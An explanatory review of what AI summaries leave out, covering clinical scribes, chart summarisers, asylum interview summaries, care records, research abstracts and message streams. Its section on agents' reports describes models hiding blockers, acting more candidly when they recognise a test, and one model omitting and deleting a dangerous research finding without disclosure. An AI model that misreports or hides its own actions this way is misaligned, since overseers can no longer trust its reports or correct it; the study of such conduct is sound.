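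These results may be less contradictory than they look. Palm and colleagues used an index that is high whenever two raters give similar scores. If both raters give nearly every note a 4 or a 5, the index will be high even if they disagree about which notes are better, while the correlation between their scores can be close to zero. Comparing scribes requires agreement about which notes are better, which the correlation measures.

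### What clinicians' own notes omit

Brunner and colleagues' raters gave scribes their lowest marks for thoroughness, and clinicians have the same weakness. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits to US veterans' clinics that used no scribes. Thoroughness scored 3.7 out of 5, the lowest of the seven qualities rated. Only 15 notes fully covered the biomedical issues that patients had raised. Psychosocial issues were fully covered in 22 notes when the patient had raised them and in 45 when the clinician had.

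The paper's figures give the share of notes that leave out at least one patient-raised issue. The share of issues omitted could be a good deal lower, so the figures don't establish the paper's claim that most patient-raised issues go unrecorded.

Those clinicians knew about the cameras. For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians and secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes left out 455 findings and falsely recorded 181, according to Michael Weiner and colleagues' summary of the study. That is 4.3 omissions per note, with omissions making up 72% of errors, well within the range that the earlier audits found for AI. Most errors in notes seem to be omissions, whether a clinician or an AI writes them.

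*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) compared notes written by clinicians and by software, using the 57 mock consultations that later went into the census. Five GPs listened to each consultation and marked the errors in five notes, without knowing that a clinician had written one of them. The clinicians' notes averaged 3.9 omissions and 1.3 incorrect statements, while notes from the language models of the time averaged 6.6 omissions and 3.9 incorrect statements. Omissions made up 75% of the errors in the clinicians' notes and 63% in the models', even though the clinicians omitted less, so the share of errors that are omissions doesn't show which notes leave out more.

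The five GPs often disagreed about omissions. Their agreement was 0.374, compared with 0.541 for incorrect statements, on a scale where researchers usually treat 0.667 as the minimum acceptable level. Moramarco and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to style, because some doctors write down nearly everything and others only the most important facts.

Asgari and colleagues used consultations from the same collection, and their 3.8 omissions per note is almost identical to the clinicians' 3.9. They also say they brought major errors below previously reported human rates, citing Moramarco and colleagues for the human notes. But the two groups of doctors followed different rules. One group marked relevant transcript sentences that were missing from the whole note, while the other marked facts missing from the patient's history alone. Given the census's experiment with instructions,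 a comparison like this is weak evidence.

More recent studies that score paired notes from clinicians and AI scribes disagree. In the Veterans Health Administration study that the University of Washington reported, clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes'. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the gap was widest for the low back pain visit, which was also the one with background noise. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments, and the scribe scored higher, by 37.06 to 34.6 out of 40. The scribe scored 4.56 for thoroughness, against the clinicians' 3.94, but slightly lower than the clinicians for accuracy.

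Much of this difference may come from the human notes, since the outpatient notes were written during ordinary working days and those in the veterans' study were not. Eighteen pairs is also a small sample. Studies can instead compare AI notes with notes by human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes scored about as well as scribes' notes for adults, and worse for children.

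The census includes no clinician-written notes, so it can't show whether 31.3% is better or worse than the rate for the notes the scribes replace. In a fair test, clinicians would write up the same consultations under their usual time pressure. The AI note would be scored both as a draft and after the clinician had corrected and signed it, since later readers see the signed version. Reviewers would agree which facts each note should contain before they saw any notes. The mock-consultation team proposed checklists of this kind in 2022 because its expert evaluators disagreed so much. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note could then check both sets against the same list, so the clinician and AI omission rates would have the same denominator.

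## What do summaries of patient records leave out?

An ambient scribe writes up one conversation, but a chart summariser may have to condense years of notes by dozens of people, often for a doctor who took no part in that care. Before a visit, many doctors wonder "Why is this person seeing me?" (Otto, 2026, *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data*), and the answer may be in one line of an old letter.

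Notes in patient records grew by 60% over a decade, and clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing a single chart, according to research cited in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026). Part of the growth is repeated text, because clinicians often copy from one note into the next. An old diagnosis can therefore appear in fifty notes even if the decision that overturned it was recorded only once.

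Notes in a patient's record can contradict each other, and a summary may repeat an old statement without the correction. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports such errors in a sample of answers from Scout, a record-search tool built at Duke University's health system. Only a few claims in the sample lacked support, but some of those relied on old information that newer notes contradicted.

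There may also be nobody who knows the whole record. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* points out that the details of a hospital stay are spread across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, and that one clinician can hardly keep track of them all.

Kahl and colleagues collected physicians' comments on Epic's built-in chart summariser before UC San Diego Health deployed it. In August and September 2024, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians there tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or wrong information. The physicians still viewed the tool favourably overall, and 71 comments praised a summary as accurate or relevant.

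The physicians reported what they happened to notice, and the study did not include a systematic comparison of each summary with its notes, so 46 out of 147 is not an omission rate. Because omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements, they may outnumber hallucinations by even more than nine to one.

### What the model never reads

The San Diego tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, for the notes and summary combined. Technical limits of this kind came up in 27 comments. One physician complained that the limit had restricted the summary to two notes. The model couldn't include anything from the other notes because it never received them.

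Newer models have removed most of this constraint. Kahl and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which accepts 400,000 tokens. But a tool may still read only part of the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026 Duke phased out the option to run Scout over a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. All-time tasks had cost a median of $1.51 and 30-day tasks $0.13, though the paper doesn't give cost as the reason for the change. A task with the two-year window will miss an operation from 2015 unless a recent note mentions it.

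Some tools also search the record first and write only from what the search returns, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search misses a passage, the model can't include it, however much text the model is able to read. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this type, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The tool summarised records that new patients brought from other hospitals as PDF files in many formats.

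In a first test on 50 charts, two breast specialists judged the summaries' mammogram information complete in 92% of cases and the ultrasound information complete in 91%. For the 18 patients who had an MRI scan, they judged the MRI information complete only 44% of the time. The summaries also left out the type of biopsy about 40% of the time. The team then changed the tool so that it would consistently include the type of biopsy and the type of clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast to show where they took the sample.

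Surgeons and physician assistants used the revised tool on 62 charts in September 2025 and rated each summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The share of summaries scoring 4 or 5 was 84% for accuracy, 81% for usefulness and 55% for thoroughness, the lowest of the five. The users described errors in 25 summaries, and the researchers classed 13 errors as critical, meaning they could affect treatment. Some were wrong statements, such as naming the wrong breast, and others were omissions, including MRI findings, findings in the other breast and a genetic variant.

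One summary did not mention that a biopsy clip had moved out of place, which matters because a surgeon may use the clip to find the tumour. The team had told the tool to report the type of clip, but that did not ensure that it would report the displacement, because a list of required items only helps with the facts that somebody thought to include.

Park and colleagues don't separate facts that the search missed from facts that the model received but left out. The thoroughness ratings may also be too high, because someone who reads the summary first may not go on to check the record for missing facts. The team did not specify whether users should read the record before or after the summary, and half of the eight people who answered a follow-up survey said they used the tool before doing their own review.

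### What the model reads and leaves out

The token limit does not easily explain two of the San Diego cases. In one, the summary left out that the patient was having tests for a possible kidney transplant, although the physician found this in one of the notes that the tool had summarised.

The other summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although her medications for it had changed. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against mentioning symptoms that affect women, and the reviewers filed the comment under bias instead of missing information. A single case can't show a bias, but this one was plainly also an omission, so the count of 46 depends on how the reviewers sorted the comments.

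Kahl and colleagues suggest that some of the omissions occurred because the tool used one fixed set of instructions for every department, although emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a record.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a task in which the model had very little to read. The study used 100 visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was given a single clinician's note, with a median length of about 800 words, and wrote a summary of about 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents then compared each summary with its note.

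Of the 100 summaries, 47 omitted something clinically relevant, 42 contained a hallucination and 10 contained an inaccuracy. The model had no long record to search and no token limit to exceed, so neither problem can explain the 47 summaries with omissions.

The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut. The summaries also left out scans, symptoms and specialist consultations. Two summaries didn't mention allergies, and one left out a report of a suspicious injury. An attending physician rated how much harm each error could cause, from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged only 0.67. Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement.

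The study probably makes hallucinations look more common than they would be in a hospital. Its notes had identifying details blacked out, unlike a hospital's own records, and in 15 cases the model invented something to fill a blank.

### Comparison with clinicians' summaries

Clinicians also leave things out of summaries, and on one set of records they did so more often than GPT-4. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British primary care doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. A doctor and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors rated both summaries without being told who wrote them.

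The raters found that GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information. They still preferred the doctors' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10, probably in part because GPT-4's had more padding. Raters agreed that the summary was free of superfluous information in 91.9% of cases for the doctors' summaries, but only 40.5% for GPT-4's.

These records were far tidier than real ones. The doctors read one in a median of seven minutes, and a record of ten entries has little room for the repetition and contradictions found in a hospital chart. The blinding was also weak, because raters correctly guessed the author about 90% of the time.

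A Dutch comparison on real records had the opposite result. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) used Epic's tool for drafting the account of a hospital stay. The tool ran on GPT-4o with a 128,000-token limit, and the researchers did not cut any of the notes to fit. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from a hospital in Groningen in April 2025, without knowing which were the tool's. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the tool and 5 for the physicians. Correctness was about equal, and the tool scored higher for conciseness.

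Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, and the tool's in 85.3%. Some of the gap in completeness may come from the input, because the model got laboratory results, scans and details of operations only where a note mentioned them, while a physician could look them up or remember them.

The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. In the British study, GPT-4 omitted less but included more unnecessary detail. In the Groningen study, the model had instructions to leave out routine details, and it wrote more concise but less complete summaries. How much a tool omits depends partly on how its makers balance brevity against completeness, so neither result is strong evidence about language models in general.

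Gao and colleagues measured what clinicians produce with the help of a tool called Scout, which is closer to everyday use. In their randomised trial, 20 clinical staff at Duke each completed ten tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Senior physicians, who did not know which tasks had been done with Scout, scored the work for completeness from 0 to 10. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher and took 37.6% less time.

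The researchers had planned to test only whether Scout made the work worse, so the gain in completeness needs confirmation. The tasks also specified which information to find, and participants had to verify what Scout gave them. With an open request to summarise a patient's record, the model has to select the important information itself, and the San Diego tool fell short at that selection.

### Have omission rates fallen?

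The published evidence doesn't show whether newer models leave out less. A proper test would run older and newer models on the same records and count omissions by the same rules. Williams and colleagues did this for two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, and the share with a hallucination fell from 64% to 42%. The share with an omission barely changed, from 50% to 47%, although GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter, so it did somewhat better for their length.

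More recent figures come from methods too different to extend that comparison. Stanford (2026) reported that feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries mentioned omissions in 25% of them. Williams and colleagues found about twice that rate, but with different records and reviewers. Lin and colleagues used software to look for gaps in 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. That model dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

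Hospitals that have deployed these tools mostly measure things other than omissions. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets clinicians at Stanford ask questions about a patient's record. An automated check of 719 summaries from late 2025 found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. The check splits a summary into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the record, so it doesn't detect information that the summary leaves out.

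Gao and colleagues ran much the same check on Scout and write that omissions still need proper analysis. Duke has since opened the tool to its whole health system. Yeh and colleagues report that 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks by August 2026, but their study did not retest the quality of its answers. The University of Pennsylvania team behind Chart Hero is evaluating how much time it saves. Becker's reports in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that NYU Langone now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, which helps a reader check what the summary includes.

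User feedback could reveal some omissions, but only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give any. Simple ratings are also a poor substitute for comments. In San Diego, physicians had to rate each summary positive or negative for the vendor, but some summaries they rated positive had problems that they described only in the optional comment box.

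## What do summaries of case files, research and message streams leave out?

Officials outside medicine also use AI summaries, and the people concerned can have as much at stake as patients. The UK Home Office uses a language model tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, to condense transcripts of interviews with asylum seekers for the officials who decide their claims. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

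### Asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two decision-making units for two eight-week periods between May and October 2024. In the first period 60 decision-makers had the AI tool, and in the second 45 did. Another 15 worked without it each time. Those with the tool logged 334 cases, and those without it logged 95.

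Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't separate the two faults, so 9% is not an omission rate. It also doesn't report how serious a gap had to be before a specialist withdrew the summary. That threshold could greatly affect the figure, as the strictness of the review did in the census of three scribes.

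After the first period, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. Some interviewees also complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simpler.

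Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions and found similar results with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the summaries had already passed the specialists' check, and a tool without that check might do worse.

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. The minister, Alex Norris, was asked what the department was doing to stop summaries with missing or inaccurate information from reaching caseworkers. He replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He did not mention specialists checking each summary first, as they did in the pilot.

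An omission in the summary should do little damage if every official still reads the whole transcript. But the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so officials were reading either less or faster. Users described the summary as a refresher, which suggests it mostly replaced a second reading of a case they already knew. Some may also have read less closely the first time. The pilot relied on officials' own accounts of what they did, so it can't confirm either explanation.

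In a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, lawyers argue that the tool writes new text for the decision-maker instead of indexing the existing evidence, and so filters what the applicant said. They think this could give applicants grounds to challenge a decision.

### Care records

Checking a summary for omissions normally requires someone to decide what it should have contained. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), avoided that judgement for one kind of omission in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a male and a female version of each, both describing the same needs.

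Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two 2019 models, T5 and BART, as benchmarks. They produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, 48 for each person. Rickman compared the sentiment of the paired summaries (how positive or negative the language was) and the words they used. One pair can differ by chance, because a model may word the same summary differently each time, but a difference that persists over thousands of pairs must come from the gender, since nothing else in the record changed.

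The words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in Gemma's summaries for men, according to Local Government Lawyer, while similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described in less serious terms. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, the summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman described her as "independent" despite her limitations. A caseworker who saw only the woman's summary would have less reason to ask about her mobility.

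LSE reports that Llama 3 did not use different language for men and women. Llama 3 belongs to the same generation as Gemma, so not every language model of that age shared Gemma's bias. Google has since released newer versions of Gemma, and the result may not apply to them. Councils would have to run the test on the model they use.

However, the method can't detect information that a model leaves out of both summaries. If a model omits a fall from both the man's summary and the woman's, the two still match. Llama 3's clean result therefore shows that it treated the two versions alike, but not how much it omitted from both. The measure also combines omission with softer wording, so it can't give a separate rate for either.

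It would also have worked poorly on the San Diego chart summary that left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, because nobody can write a plausible male version of that record.

### Research summaries

Doctors and policymakers also rely on summaries of research. When these summaries leave something out, it is often a qualifier such as the dose, the length of the trial or the kind of patient. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models by collecting 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles.

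They did not list the missing qualifiers one by one. Instead they coded whether the conclusions in each text were "restricted" or "generalized". A conclusion counted as generalized if it met any of these conditions:

- it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic)
- it reported a result in the present tense
- it recommended an action

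When a summary had a generalized conclusion and the original had none, they called this an overgeneralisation.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking other treatment. It also reported no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in this group. The summary leaves out the dose, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also calls the drug safe, which the quoted conclusion does not.

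Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one, first when the model was asked only for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
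| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy led every model in the table except Claude to generalize conclusions more often. Across all the summaries of abstracts, the request roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. A manager who adds "be accurate" to a prompt and then checks the summaries less carefully may be worse off than before.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that most of the newer models overgeneralised more than the older ones, although Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in any version tested. The newest tests date from March 2025, and models have changed a lot since, so the ranking is probably out of date. The study still shows that more capable models do not necessarily summarise more carefully.

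Some of the reported ratios are ratios of odds, which makes the increases sound larger than they are. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had about 39 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion, but the share with such a conclusion rose from 20% of abstracts to between 76% and 93% of summaries, depending on the prompt.

A bigger problem is that the measure treats a change of tense as a broader claim. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. The summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as a broader claim because the past tense ties the result to the people studied, but many readers would consider the summary fair.

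Changes in tense also seem to account for the totals. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, the published version of the paper, gives detailed counts for the four older models. Under every prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries is identical to the number that moved from past to present tense. The same probably holds for the newer models, since a generic claim is in the present tense by definition. The finding that three of the newer models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases therefore doesn't measure the share of summaries that lost a dose or a patient group, which could be a good deal smaller.

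The comparison with human writers is more reliable because the same coding was applied to the human and AI summaries. The 100 clinical articles each had an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of containing one were almost five times those for the expert summaries. Claude, the most careful model on the abstracts, was not part of this comparison, so the result doesn't cover language models in general. But the result differs from the evidence on clinical notes, where clinicians leave out a great deal themselves. The digest's writers are experts whose job is to summarise, and they presumably have more time for it than clinicians writing notes between patients.

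How much a lost qualifier matters also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A cardiologist may be able to fill in the missing limits from memory, but a benefits official probably can't.

### Message streams

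Email threads, chat channels and patient messages keep growing, and nobody has gone back to reconcile earlier messages with later ones. The studies of asylum interviews, care records and research papers all used finished texts, so their rates don't carry over to message streams. The points below are based mostly on reasoning about how streams work, with invented examples. They give grounds to expect certain omissions but don't show how common those omissions are.

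A summary can miss a late message that cancels earlier ones. Suppose a supplier confirms a delivery for Friday, and six colleagues spend the morning arranging staff for it. That afternoon, someone writes that the supplier has moved it to Wednesday. A digest could report that the supplier had confirmed Friday and that the team had arranged cover. Both statements are well supported in the thread, but one short message makes them useless. Scribes have made the same kind of mistake within a single conversation, as with the withdrawn thumb splint, and record tools have made it across notes.

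A digest can also go out of date without any fault in the model. If the software writes it at three o'clock and the delivery date changes before a manager reads it at five, the digest is complete for the thread it summarized but misleads the manager. A study of digests would count this as an omission only if it compared the digest with the thread at the time of reading rather than the time of writing, so it would have to choose between the two.

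Many people speak in a message stream, and it matters who said what. A meeting summary might reasonably say "The team agreed to launch in March", unless the one person who objected was the engineer responsible for testing. A director who missed the meeting would not notice the omission, though someone who attended might. British GPs find AI scribes error-prone when several people are in the room, and a consultation with three people is much simpler than a channel with forty.

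How often a view appears is a poor guide to its importance, especially in public consultations. Imagine that a council asks about closing a footbridge for repairs and receives 2,000 responses: 1,940 are copies of a campaign letter in favour, 48 object to the cost, and 12 come from wheelchair users who point out that the diversion has steps. A summary that ranks views by frequency will lead with the support, then mention the cost, and may well leave out the steps. Those 12 responses may be the only ones with information the council didn't already have.

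A summary can also mention all three views and still lose their proportions. If it attributes the cost objection and the steps to "some respondents", the reader can't tell 48 from 12. If it begins "Respondents support the closure", it has dropped the quantifier, the kind of change Peters and Chin-Yee found most often in research summaries. Their finding is the closest measured evidence for this problem, though a model may behave differently with 2,000 short letters than with one abstract. Product reviews pose a similar problem, and researchers at UC San Diego have studied how AI summaries of them influence buyers.

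A patient might send fifteen messages over a month, fourteen about appointments and repeat prescriptions and one that mentions chest tightness since Tuesday. A summary that describes the thread as "mostly administrative" is accurate, but it leaves out the one message that needed a prompt reply.

Phone notifications shorten message streams to a line or two. People use these notifications to decide whether to open the messages, so an omission can keep them from reading the originals at all.

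Rickman's paired design would suit message streams. Researchers could take a real thread and make two versions, one with the cancelling message and one without. If a model writes the same summary for both, it has missed the cancellation, and judges don't have to decide what was important. Researchers could do the same with an urgent message and also vary its place in the thread, because a fact's position in a long input can affect whether a model uses it.

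### Agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs and correcting its mistakes. At the end it usually writes a report, which summarizes a log of its actions that few people read. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that sessions can run for hours, and that people watch less of a session the longer it runs and come back to a summary.

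Suppose a manager asks an agent for total sales from twelve regional files, but one file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total. If the report doesn't mention the missing file, the manager will assume the figure covers all twelve regions. As with the halved paracetamol dose in the scribe census, the omission makes the remaining statement false.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception", which implies something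 worse than careless summarizing.

The size of the increase is less clear. Owen relays a headline from The New Stack, a technology site, that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen gives no absolute rate and does not say which model Astra was compared with. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter little to most users, but one from 30% to 60% would make the reports close to worthless. "Hiding coding failures" also may not mean quite the same thing as failing to mention an obstacle.

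Test results may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may report more candidly there than it does at work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, but Mowshowitz finds little reassurance in this because GPT-6 Astra already seemed badly aligned to him.

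An agent can also omit a finding from a report because of what the finding is. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were autonomous research agents and had to report their progress to an organisation. Each prompt listed one main scientific finding first, then two or three lesser ones. In the cases of interest, the main finding could be misused. One example was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The researchers never called the finding dangerous in the prompt, but they mentioned that the reports often leaked to the military.

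OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs, it both omitted the finding and deleted the result. Astra and two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the result and disclosed every deletion.

This is one invented scenario, and it might not predict what agents do in a real laboratory. Kezin and colleagues also quote a report in which GPT-5.6 included the factoring result and recommended treating it as top priority, so the omission is not a failure to recognise what matters. Some people may think the model was right to keep such a result from an army, but the organisation would have had no way of knowing that the model had made that choice. In one run the agent deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through some routine files and reported only the ordinary findings.

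## Why do language models leave out facts that matter?

A fact can drop out at four points between an event and its summary. The software may never record it, or may record it without passing it to the language model. The model may receive the fact but leave it out, or include it but drop a qualifier. A better language model can fix only the last two problems, because in the first two the fact never reaches the model.

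### Facts that never reach the model

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) points out that each stage of an ambient scribe works only from the previous stage's output, so a later stage cannot recover details of the visit that the microphone missed.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 14 of 17 family doctors described scribes leaving out information that nobody had put into words. Patients point and say it hurts "here", so some doctors now name the body part aloud. Doctors also stay silent on purpose. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, but waited until after the visit to write that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Adding video, as in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, might capture the pointing but can't capture what the doctor keeps private.

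Transcription and summaries are also worse for some patients than for others. Kuhn cites research on home health visits that found speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) found that summaries were poorer when patients switched languages during the consultation. In that study, the AI scribe's notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptom variables, because doctors hadn't described their examinations aloud in enough detail.

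Sometimes the missing fact is in a record the model wasn't given. One family doctor saw a patient with metastatic cancer, and they discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Neither mentioned the cancer because both knew about it, and the AI scribe's note didn't include it. A scribe that also received the patient's chart could probably have included it.

Chart summarisers have access to the chart, but the model may receive only part of it. The San Diego tool had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and hardware can restrict the input even when a model's own limit is much higher. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) used patient records that averaged about 78,000 tokens. One of the models could accept 128,000 tokens, but Basu cut its input to 16,384, about a fifth of an average record, because much longer inputs exceeded the graphics processor's memory.

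*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) reports that privacy rules push French hospitals towards smaller models run on their own premises, which can make omissions worse.

### Choosing facts within a budget

A summary has room for only some of the facts that do reach the model, so selection is a budget problem. Suppose fact $i$ takes $c_i$ words to state and is worth $v_i(q)$ to a reader with question $q$. The best summary of at most $L$ words is the set of facts $S$ that solves

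$$\max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} v_i(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le L$$

An ideal summary contains the facts with the highest total value that fit within the length limit. A language model doesn't calculate this total, but it can be used as a standard for judging the model's summary. The standard is simplified, because some facts are worth little without others. For example, a dose is useless without the name of the drug.

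The value of each fact depends on $q$, so the best summary of the same consultation can change with $q$. In this invented example, a patient sees a GP about sciatica, a pain that runs from the back down the leg. The values are out of 10, and the summary can have at most 28 words.

| Fact | Words | Value to follow-up doctor | Value to benefits assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciatica for six weeks with no bladder or bowel symptoms | 10 | 9 | 3 |
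| Ibuprofen stopped because of stomach pain | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Started amitriptyline 10 mg at night | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Physiotherapy referral, review in four weeks | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Walks about 50 metres before stopping | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Daughter helps with washing and dressing | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Cannot sit longer than twenty minutes | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The best summary for the follow-up doctor contains the first four facts, which use all 28 words. It scores 31 points for that doctor, who can continue the treatment from it. It scores only 7 for the assessor, who has to decide how much help the patient needs in daily life. It describes her sciatica and new prescription, but nothing in it suggests that she needs help getting dressed.

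The assessor's best summary, also 28 words long, keeps the diagnosis and the last three facts but leaves out both medicines. It is worth 28 points to the assessor but only 17 to the doctor.

A 46-word limit would leave room for all seven facts and serve both readers. But a real consultation contains many more facts, and a summary that included everything any future reader might want would be almost as long as the transcript.

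A tight length limit also favours dropping qualifiers. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a model that reports "antibiotic given" when the source specifies ceftriaxone, 1 g every 24 hours. The vague version is four words shorter and still appears to cover the treatment. It is enough for someone who only needs to know that the patient was treated, but not for the doctor deciding on the next dose. Three of the six scribes that Ha and colleagues tested replaced specific details with generalisations.

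### Where a model's priorities come from

If the prompt doesn't describe the reader, the model's own priorities largely determine what stays in the summary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) studied these priorities by having thirteen models summarise texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, then checking which questions could still be answered from each summary.

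Even ten-word summaries of clinical trial reports usually indicated what the trial was about, but statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Yet all three physicians consulted gave significant results the top importance score of 5, while the models' behaviour implied a score of 2.5.

Each model's priorities barely changed from one run to the next, but they matched the experts' ratings poorly. The average correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a baseline that picked text at random reached 0.22. The experts also disagreed with each other, with correlations from 0.60 for meetings down to 0.16 for astrophysics papers, so some of the mismatch is due to the lack of a single right answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

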